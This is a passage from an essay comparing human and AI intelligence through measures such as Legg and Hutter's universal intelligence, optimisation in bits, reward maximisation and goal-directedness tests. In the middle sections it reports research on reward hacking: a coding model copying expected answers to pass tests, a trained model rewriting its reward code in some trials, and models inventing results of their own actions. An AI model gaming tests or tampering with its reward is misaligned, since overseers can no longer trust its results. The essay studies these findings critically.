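Adding up scores across many environments also reduces the effect of luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Answering "yes" wins the money for the first twelve notes, but on the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. "Yes" was still the more intelligent answer, and over many environments the player who notices patterns should do better.

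The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it plays chess superbly but can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity the program can use. Looking ahead also raises an agent's score. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs.

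AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its history and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's measure.

The definition's wording does what Chen asks, because "policy", "environment" and "expected reward" mean the same whether the agent is a person or a machine, at least in a game. It is harder to say what would count as reward in the rest of a person's life. Legg and Hutter also don't care how an agent gets its results, so they would call a gigantic table of prepared answers intelligent if it worked in enough environments. They respond to Searle's Chinese room by arguing that understanding matters only if it affects performance, in which case Υ already partly measures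 it.

### When the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is in. Legg and Hutter therefore define K relative to a *reference machine*, a general-purpose computer with its own programming language. In the following invented example, there are only three environments:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
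| Coin game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Trading game | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.1/16 + 0.1/64, or about 0.233. B's is 0.6/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/64, or about 0.220. So A is slightly more intelligent by this measure, although B is far better in two of the three environments. Another reference machine might use a language that makes the trading game easy to describe (2 bits) and the coin game harder (6 bits). With that machine, A's score falls to about 0.045 and B's rises to about 0.291, even though neither agent has changed.

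Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a reference machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. The best way to raise an agent's score would then be to make it good at those environments.

The choice of machine can greatly change an environment's weight, even though a theorem limits its effect on complexity. Switching machines can lengthen the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. An extra 100 bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a million-bit text. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a difference of 4 bits changes the weight by a factor of 16, as it did for the coin game and the trading game, and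 a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the weights given to environments. In one environment, one first action leads to "heaven", with the highest reward for ever, and another leads to "hell", with no reward ever again. The paper gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and shares the remaining 0.001 among all the environments in the usual way. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is a legitimate version of the measure. But an agent scores above 0.999 if its first action happens to lead to heaven and below 0.001 if it leads to hell, whatever else the agent can do.

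They also prove, more generally, that any policy a computer could carry out can score as close as you like to the maximum under some choice of weights. This is done by giving a large weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the chosen policy, and then gives it no reward from that point on. Under some weights, even doing nothing is rated as almost the most intelligent policy, while others bring AIXI's score close to zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

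Bill Hibbard similarly argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that, with a suitable reference machine, an agent's score can depend almost entirely on its performance in any single environment you choose. This is a problem because performance in one environment can't distinguish intelligence from rote behavior. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that, if chance plays no part, an agent that ignores everything it observes can match any other agent's total reward in a given environment by repeating that agent's actions.

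### Searching for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the choice of reference machine. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Changing the weight given to each environment affects a generalist's score less than a specialist's. But they acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant solution.

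Legg and Veness put the suggestion into practice by generating random programs to serve as environments. They used a very small programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random numbers. Short programs come up more often, so simpler environments automatically get more weight. They ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. The test ranked several learning programs in a sensible order. They used only one reference machine, so their results don't show how much the ranking would change with another.

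They also considered a reference machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and simple physics built in. Each challenge would then have roughly the weight it has in reality. This seems the most promising reply if the aim is to compare people with AI agents, but a nurse and a software agent face very different challenges. Someone would have to decide how to mix those challenges when choosing the machine, so the problem of weighting abilities remains.

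The weights that Leike and Hutter construct are obviously contrived, and both agree that we should regard such weights as unnatural. But it is hard to say what "natural" means. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to answer this by deriving a stable set of probabilities for machines from how easily they can imitate one another, but he proved that no such set exists. One could instead require that a machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

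### Do simple environments count too much?

Even if everyone agrees on the machine, the simplest environments strongly influence the score. In the invented example, the 2-bit game has 76% of the total weight. Alexander discusses the objection that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits, about what a computer normally uses to store twelve letters of text, determine almost the whole score. Their share depends on the machine, because each extra bit halves a program's weight but also doubles the number of possible programs. Still, any particular environment as complex as a school or an office would have almost no effect on the score.

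Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think agents should, on average, do better if they use Occam's razor. That is a good reason to favour the simpler of two environments when both fit what the agent has seen so far, but a weaker reason to give a coin game more weight than a school. An examiner could still reward Occam's razor by starting every test in the same complex world and giving more weight to the simpler ways it might continue.

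Alexander avoids weights by treating environments as voters, each of which votes for whichever agent earned more reward in it. A reasonable voting method should respect unanimous preferences, and its result between two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that, with finitely many voters, any method that meets both conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, some methods meet both conditions without a dictator.

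Nobody can write one of these methods down, because the proof that they exist doesn't provide an example. They are also at the opposite extreme from Legg and Hutter's formula, because no finite group of environments can affect the result. Examiners can run only finitely many tests, so they could never find out which agent had won.

### A test for people and a simple program

Legg and Hutter said they didn't know how people would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for dealing with the senses, and some learning programs might do better in abstract environments.

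In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried this out using a simplified version of a test that develops Legg and Hutter's approach. The player moves between cells linked by a random set of paths. Two other characters, Good and Evil, leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. Both repeat a fixed sequence of moves and behave alike except for the sign of their rewards, so a player moving at random should average zero. Nobody tells the player which character is which. The best approach is to work out where Good is going and follow it.

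Each test had seven exercises, each with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves, and a person could finish it in about 20 minutes. Twenty people took it, all PhD students or staff in a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that they wouldn't get hints that the program didn't have. The researchers compared them with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every reward. Before the test, the researchers tried 400 combinations of settings for the program and kept the best.

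| | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

The difference wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the two were equally good. The reported statistics suggest that the people's true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.09 below the program's to about 0.05 above it. Even a lead of 0.05 for the people would be a poor result for a test of intelligence, because they were academics and the program only updates a table of numbers. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they conclude that the test wasn't general enough.

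Details of the experiment may partly explain the result. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, the program's settings suited the task, and 20 people is a small sample. Both people and the program did worse as the characters' routes became more complex, but the correlation was stronger for the program (−0.44, against −0.26 for people). Harder exercises might therefore have favoured people. But the participants already found some of the hardest routes very difficult, and longer exercises would help Q-learning, which needs a lot of practice.

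Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect that environments chosen by their simplicity mostly contain very simple patterns, and that even the complex environments chosen this way offer little chance for rich interaction. They would give more weight to environments in which players can build on what they have learned, deal with others and get responses to their actions.

Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which people designed by hand, support this diagnosis. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still did far worse on the games than people, although it is far more capable than Q-learning. Legg and Hutter's framework of actions, observations and rewards can therefore produce a test that separates people from machines. The framework seems to work better when people choose the environments, but this gives up the neutrality the formula was supposed to provide.

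### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky proposed another way to measure success in *Optimization*, a short essay from 2008. He asks how small a target the agent has hit. List all the possible outcomes in order of the agent's preference, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total number. The result in bits is:

optimisation = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least this good)

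Reaching the best 1/1,024 of outcomes therefore counts as 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome counts as about 20. The second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least that good. Like a predictor's loss, the number of bits measures surprise. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky explains it as how surprising so good an outcome would be if nobody had been trying to achieve it.

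A score in bits depends on which options we count, so sharing a unit isn't enough to compare a person arranging a wedding with an AI agent designing a chip. If a woman books the best of a city's 1,024 restaurants, she scores 10 bits. If only eight had a free table and we count only those, the same booking scores 3 bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, replaces the count with the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. An outcome then counts as 2 bits if there was a 1/4 chance of doing at least that well by default. This is an improvement because getting a taco in a desert should count for more than getting one in Berkeley, an example from a reader's comment on the review. The reader objects that working out these default probabilities is the whole problem, since knowing them already means knowing how hard the task was. Choosing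 a reference machine poses a similar problem, since in both cases the score depends on a distribution that someone has to supply.

The measure also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets about 0.6 bits whether it is nearly perfect or nearly the worst. The review's proposed fix is to calculate what share of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But anyone can then push an agent's score towards zero by adding a catastrophe to the list of outcomes, even one with no chance of happening.

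A high score for a single outcome may also be due to luck or money. Someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery has hit a 20-bit target, and a billionaire can hit many targets by paying other people. Yudkowsky calls intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning that the agent succeeds in many areas while using few resources. He suggests dividing the bits by the resources used, and considers evolution stupid by this standard because it needed millions of species and an enormous amount of time to produce its designs.

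Legg and Hutter argue that a measure of intelligence shouldn't account for the resources an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. That seems to fit the ordinary meaning of the word. Dividing by resources would also make comparisons between people and AI agents depend on whether we counted time, energy or money, as it did with the ARC-AGI-3 games. Efficiency is worth measuring, but it is better to report it separately.

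The two measures differ most in whose goals count. In Legg and Hutter's measure, an examiner supplies the rewards, so a person and a machine in the same environment face the same task. Yudkowsky's measure uses the agent's own order of preference, which has to be consistent. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences don't determine which outcomes are at least as good as B.

We can also easily invent preferences to fit what happened. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses is a 30-bit achievement for someone who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should credit an agent with a preference only if doing so helps us predict what will happen next. We have to use part of the evidence to work out what the agent wants, and only the rest can show how good it is at getting it.

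## What counts as the goal in a person and in an AI system

A person can be good at achieving goals only if something counts as their goal. When a woman plays a computer game, her goal could be scoring points, enjoying herself, or whatever her moves seem to aim at. Each of these has a counterpart in an AI agent, but some counterparts are much closer than others.

### Points and enjoyment

Chen calls a reward *external* if it comes from outside the agent, as points and treats do, and *internal* if it arises inside the agent. Comparing external rewards can be misleading when agents have different goals, even if points are counted the same way for everyone. Chen gives the example of a puzzle game in which the AI agent's designers want the highest score, while the person mostly wants to have fun. Suppose she could get 100 points by repeating one dull trick, but she tries a more amusing route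 and gets 80. She may still be a better player than an AI agent that gets 90.

The same problem affects comparisons between people. Examiners can reduce it by paying for results, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with its testers. An AI agent may also have goals other than the score. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which can conflict with doing a task precisely. The paper compares this to how people and animals weigh a stated goal against background goals such as saving energy. A score therefore reflects both ability and effort, for people and AI agents alike.

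### Delayed gratification

Chen also argues that defining intelligence as maximising reward favours greedy agents. In the psychologist Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments, a child could eat a treat at once or wait and get more. Most people think waiting is more intelligent, but Chen says a greedy agent gets the most reward at every stage.

This objection applies only to a definition that considers one step at a time, whereas Legg and Hutter use total reward. In their example, one agent settles for a reward of 0.9 in every round, while another first explores for 80 rounds. The greedy agent leads until round 640, when both have a total of 576, and the explorer leads from then on.

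Someone still has to decide how much a later reward is worth. A standard method multiplies a reward by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. If γ is 0.95, the explorer's weighted average is 0.21 and the greedy agent's is 0.9. If γ is 0.999, the explorer's average rises to 0.94, while the greedy agent's stays at 0.9. Developers can choose γ when they train an AI agent, but people differ in how patient they are.

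Waiting also makes sense only if the promised reward is likely to come. In a 2013 study by Celeste Kidd and colleagues, an adult made promises about art supplies to 28 children, keeping them for half the children and breaking them for the rest. Each child was then offered a second marshmallow for waiting 15 minutes before eating the first. Nine of the 14 children who had seen the adult keep the promises waited the full time, compared with one of the other 14. A child who had learned not to trust the adult may have maximised reward by eating the marshmallow immediately.

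Chen also worries that a final total can't show whether a child had foresight or luck, since a child who ends up with more marshmallows may not have planned it. That is a fair criticism of a single trial, but examiners can repeat the test and vary the offer so that waiting sometimes doesn't earn more marshmallows. A child who waits only when it does has probably foreseen the result.

### "Reward is enough"

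In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) give reward a much larger role, hypothesising that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as "subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social skill. Silver and colleagues suggest that in a sufficiently complex world, even an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, invent tools and found a company.

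Silver and colleagues define the agent as only the part that makes decisions, and they treat its body as part of the environment. The squirrel's hunger therefore comes from outside the agent, just as points in a game come from outside the program playing it. This gives "reward" the same meaning for the squirrel and the program, but it removes Chen's distinction between external and internal reward.

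The hypothesis explains where abilities come from but doesn't provide a way to rank agents. Silver and colleagues expect different rewards in different environments to produce forms of intelligence whose abilities are "impressive, and yet incomparable".

Language models fit the hypothesis only partly. Silver and colleagues argued that prediction alone isn't enough for intelligence because it doesn't tell an agent which action to choose, and that learning from human data may limit a system to what people already do. Yet language models gained much of their ability by predicting human text, before any training by reward. Training by reward then made them much more capable, as the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 suggests. Counting accurate prediction as a reward would save the hypothesis, but then almost any training would count as maximising reward.

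### One number for several needs

Silver and colleagues assume reward is a single number at each step, and say that this number can combine several objectives by weighting them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that people and animals have several needs, such as food, water and avoiding pain, and that weighting can't represent every sensible compromise between them.

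For example, suppose a hiker can take a pack with 10 units of food and no water, one with 10 units of water and no food, or one with 4 units of each. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the mixed pack always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5. No weights rank the mixed pack first, although it may be the only one that keeps her alive. Scoring each pack by its smaller supply gives 0, 0 and 4, which does rank the mixed pack first. The example therefore rules out weighted sums, but not every way of scoring the packs with a single number.

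Strict priorities are harder to represent. Suppose someone would give up any amount of money for the slightest increase in safety. If money and safety can both vary continuously, no single number can represent that preference.

A person's needs also change in importance. Vamplew and colleagues say that one region of the brain may value different things on a common scale, but that their relative values depend on the person's condition, so food is worth more to someone who is hungry. A single number could account for this if it varied with the person's hunger, but to calculate it, researchers would need to know a lot about the person's body at each moment.

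Another question is whether reward can express every goal. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) distinguishes this hypothesis from the claim about abilities in *Reward is enough*, and sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

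*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed with a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience. Suppose a robot visits two rooms and should turn on the light in exactly one of them, no matter which. The reward in each room depends only on what the robot does there. If "on, off" and "off, on" both earn the highest total, M, their four rewards add up to 2M. "On, on" and "off, off" use the same four rewards, so at least one of them must also earn M or more, and the robot has no reason to avoid it. The problem disappears if the reward can depend on what happened in the previous room. A person could easily follow the instruction, but an agent tested with a Markov reward could fail because the reward doesn't express the goal, and the test could wrongly count that failure as a lack of intelligence.

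### Dopamine and training reward

People often describe dopamine as the brain's reward. Vamplew and colleagues point out that it seems instead to signal an error in predicting reward:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a light came on. At first the neurons responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had learned that juice followed the light, the neurons responded to the light instead, and their activity dipped if the juice didn't come.

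This makes dopamine a poor candidate for what an intelligent person maximises. If her expectations are accurate on average, her prediction errors average zero, however well her life is going. Adding up the errors would favour people who keep underestimating how well things will turn out.

Training by reward often uses a similar calculation. Suppose a language model attempts a mathematics problem four times and gets it right twice, earning a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. In one common method, the training program subtracts the average reward, 0.5, from each reward and adjusts the weights to make the right answers (+0.5) more likely and the wrong ones (−0.5) less likely. If all four answers are right, the differences are zero and those attempts don't change the weights. Dopamine resembles these differences more than the reward itself.

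The similarity usually ends when training ends. Chen writes that the importance of rewards is fixed in AI agents after training, whereas the brain keeps updating it. More fundamentally, a model usually receives no reward signal when it answers a user, while people continue to feel hunger and pain. A game may show the model its score, but the score is then text in the context window and normally doesn't change the weights. Researchers therefore can't compare a person's internal reward with a model's during most tests, even if they could measure the person's.

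### Reward without reward-seeking

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that we shouldn't assume a model will still pursue the reward from its training when nobody is calculating it. In his view, reward strengthens whatever in the network led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. The robot may come to care about putting rubbish in bins without caring about the button. If the bin is the only red object in the room, the training is also consistent with a robot that cares about reaching red objects.

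Turner counts an agent as optimising reward only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. By this test, most people wouldn't count as optimising pleasure. A woman who enjoys feeding her dog probably wouldn't give up feeding it for a pill that gave her the same enjoyment while the dog went hungry.

Chen gives the example of a laundry robot that deliberately soils clean clothes and earns more reward by washing them. The robot has misunderstood what its owner wants, but it needn't be seeking reward, since it might just want to wash things. The same goes for a coding model that passes a test by copying the expected answers into its program. To find out whether a model that cheats would also tamper with its reward, Anthropic's researchers trained one on tasks it could cheat on, then gave it access to the code that calculated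 its reward. It changed the code in well under 1% of more than 32,000 trials. This suggests that cheating on tasks doesn't usually lead to tampering with reward, though it doesn't establish what the model wanted in the other trials.

Turner's argument was about learning methods that strengthen actions directly, without planning. People can plan, and some do seek pleasure for its own sake. Turner has since accepted that language models have already learned the concept of reward when training by reward begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about getting it. Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular model seeks reward.

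Vamplew and colleagues describe evolution as selecting for reproduction, but it produced people who want food, company and sex, and who don't necessarily have reproduction as a goal. It would be a mistake to measure a person's intelligence by counting her children. If Turner is right, treating training reward as a model's goal could be a similar mistake.

### Any behaviour maximises something

We could instead infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but we can find a goal to fit any behaviour. *Reward is not enough* (2022), another reply to Silver and colleagues, cites the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of defining rational behaviour as always acting in one's own interest. Suppose a man finds a wallet and returns it when he could safely have kept it. Someone can defend the definition by saying that he wanted the satisfaction of being honest, but if he had kept the wallet, they could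 have defended it just as well by saying that he was greedy.

Utility functions have the same problem. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else, so that the agent achieved the highest possible utility. This works for a mathematician, a chatbot, or a stone lying in a field. If intelligence is success at maximising utility, and any utility function is allowed, then everything is perfectly intelligent.

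Silver and colleagues concede that someone can choose a reward to fit any behaviour. They make the stronger claim that complex abilities arise from maximising simple rewards that nobody designed to produce them. This claim isn't trivial when a developer has specified the reward, but it doesn't help an observer identify the reward from the agent's behaviour alone.

### When a goal is a good explanation

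Dennett's intentional stance lets us reject the idea that a falling stone has a goal, because the supposed goal doesn't help us predict what the stone will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three of his examples. Saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curved path, but physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "turn on the heating when it gets too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. A full description of the network would list all its weights, but "it wants to win" is short and useful.

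Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that connects inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal it usually pursues in the best way. An observer who initially considers the two equally likely can then calculate:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D)

G is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and D is the average under the device descriptions. Both averages give more weight to more plausible descriptions. If G is 1/50 and D is 1/450, the probability that the system is an agent is 90%. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each possible device was a rule for reacting to the last move and to whatever was in front of the triangle.

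Limiting the goals to four balloons excludes the trivial utility function. With a larger set of goals, the observer can give less weight to complicated ones, such as a goal that merely lists everything the agent did. Orseau and colleagues also allow an agent to change goals, as people do, but only rarely. Without this limit, an observer could explain any path as a series of goals.

Whether a system has a goal still depends on the observer's choices. Agent descriptions have an advantage because they don't have to spell out how to plan, while a device description has to include the whole procedure. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent under one way of penalising slow procedures, and they suggest correcting for this by penalising complicated goals more heavily. "Has a goal" can mean the same for a person and a machine if the observer uses the same descriptions and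 penalties for both, but another observer may reach a different verdict.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In their simplest example, cheese is to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. They assume that the probability of each move is proportional to e^(β × utility). A β of 0 means the mouse moves at random, and a higher β means it moves towards the cheese more reliably.

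The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the two moves the values 2 and 1/2, so the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The natural logarithm of the probability this model assigns to the mouse's actual move averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

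A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function with a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. The researcher also supplies the set of possible utility functions. If that set included the trivial one and someone treated a stone's staying still as a choice, the completely predictable stone could again get a perfect score.

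Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that we can only measure how well someone's model of a system fits it. A mouse that approaches cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If another mouse is present, a mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell.

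Experiments can resolve some of these difficulties. A researcher could replace the cheese with bread, or feed the mouse until it was full. Psychologists use a similar method, *devaluation*, to tell goals from habits. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing it just as much after the food has lost its value, it is probably acting out of habit. Researchers can also change what an outcome is worth to an AI agent, at least by changing its instructions. Such experiments narrow down the possible goals, though they can't test every distinction that Rajcic and Søgaard might draw.

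### Ability and effort

Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour doesn't solve the problem with Chen's puzzle game, because a low score could still mean that the player lacked either skill or interest. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 14 cm on average, its abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 14) ÷ (17 − 14), or about 0.67. An agent with poor abilities can score 1 if it makes full use of them.

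Everitt and colleagues tested each model on parts of the task separately to estimate what it could do. For example, the models estimated the height of one block from measurements with random errors. They could measure as often as they liked, and more measurements gave a better estimate. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when they needed the heights for a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without doing so.

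Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse. Everitt and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and left out models that reason at length because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions, so current agents could behave quite differently.

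People could take the same tests as AI models. Psychologists already measure persistence by how long someone works on anagrams, some of which have no solution. Everitt and colleagues gave models a similar task, in which a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. But persistence can be misleading evidence of a goal, since weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating a measurement, much as a person might continue out of habit.

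The formula also assumes that agents try hard on the separate parts. A woman who was bored throughout would seem to have little ability, so her goal-directedness could be 1. If she tried hard on the parts but played the whole game for fun, her low score would correctly show that she wasn't using all her ability to get points. It wouldn't show how well she was achieving her own goal.

### Goals and mistakes

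*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, on reaching a goal square on a grid. The model did worse on larger grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

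The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. These moves could mean that the model had a slight preference for keys, or that it aimed only to reach the goal and wrongly treated the key as useful.

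In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this problem is completely general. They describe behaviour as the product of two things, a reward function R, which represents the goal, and a planner p, the process that turns a goal into behaviour:

behaviour = p(R)

An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of p and R can produce it. Suppose a man loses his queen through what looks like a blunder at chess:

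| Supposed goal | Supposed planner |
|---|---|
| To win | Good, but sometimes overlooks a threat |
| To make exactly the moves he made | Perfect |
| To avoid exactly the moves he made | Always does the worst thing for the goal |
| None | Makes these moves whatever the goal is |

All four explanations fit every move he makes. He succeeds completely under the second and fails completely under the third, so his moves alone can't show how good he is at achieving his goals.

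Watching him for longer doesn't help, because the proof covers what he would do in every possible situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the last three explanations are about as simple as any explanation of his behaviour can be. The sensible explanation is probably more complicated, since it also has to separate what he wants from the mistakes he makes.

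In everyday life, we tell people's goals from their mistakes by assuming that other people are like us. Most people who play chess want to win, and a player who groans after losing his queen probably regrets it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means we need some assumption of this kind. Assuming that an AI agent is like us is harder to justify, because a model that writes "I made a mistake" may have learned the phrase from people without sharing their goals. We could instead assume that the agent is trying to follow its instructions, but that may be exactly what we want to find out.

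The proof is only about behaviour, so evidence from inside an agent can help. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model placed itself and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's map, a mistaken belief explains it better than a desire to be somewhere else. Researchers still have to assume that the map works as a belief and that the probe has read it correctly. They could also ask a person where she thought the goal was, although her answer would be more behaviour to interpret.

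## Utility functions inferred from choices

Economists often infer what people want by offering them choices and looking for a utility function that fits their answers. The function assigns higher numbers to the options they prefer. If each action could have its own number, some function would fit any behavior, even a stone's. Economists therefore fix the list of options first and then check whether one set of numbers fits all the choices among them, which isn't always possible.

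### From preferences to numbers

A woman choosing between coffee, tea and juice has *complete* preferences if, for any two drinks, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Her preferences are *transitive* if, whenever she finds one drink at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she also finds the first at least as good as the third. A utility function can always represent complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of outcomes. One such function gives each outcome the number of outcomes on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. If she prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice, coffee gets 3, tea 2 and juice 1.

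The recipe works because of transitivity. If she prefers x to y, then x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. It is also at least as good as itself, while y is not at least as good as x, so x gets a higher number. If she instead preferred juice to coffee, her preferences would form a cycle. No numbers could fit them, because coffee's would have to be higher than tea's, tea's higher than juice's, and juice's higher than coffee's. Someone could also exploit her by charging a cent each time to swap her juice for tea, her tea for coffee and her coffee for juice. She would end up with the drink she started with and three cents less.

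These numbers only rank her options. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would fit her choices as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, so the sizes of the numbers don't show how much she prefers coffee.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how choices between gambles can reveal more. They needed two further conditions:

- **Continuity:** if she prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice, some gamble between coffee and juice is exactly as good to her as tea.
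- **Independence:** if she prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a 50% chance of coffee to a 50% chance of tea when the other 50% brings the same thing in both gambles. The same holds for any other probability above zero.

Someone who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were maximising *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. We can assign juice a utility of 0 and coffee a utility of 1. If she is then indifferent between getting tea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of juice, tea has a utility of 0.7.

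The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all her utilities by 1,000 wouldn't change any of her choices, so an AI agent with a utility of 700 hasn't necessarily done better than a person with 0.7. If we define intelligence as success at maximising utility, we therefore can't rank a person and an AI agent by how much utility each obtains.

### How people depart from the theory

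The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In this version, a lottery has 100 tickets:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, but prefer D to C. No utilities can produce both choices. The first 89 tickets pay the same in A and B, so they can't affect that choice, and the same goes for C and D. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. In symbols, preferring A to B requires

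0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U(nothing)

and preferring D to C requires the opposite.

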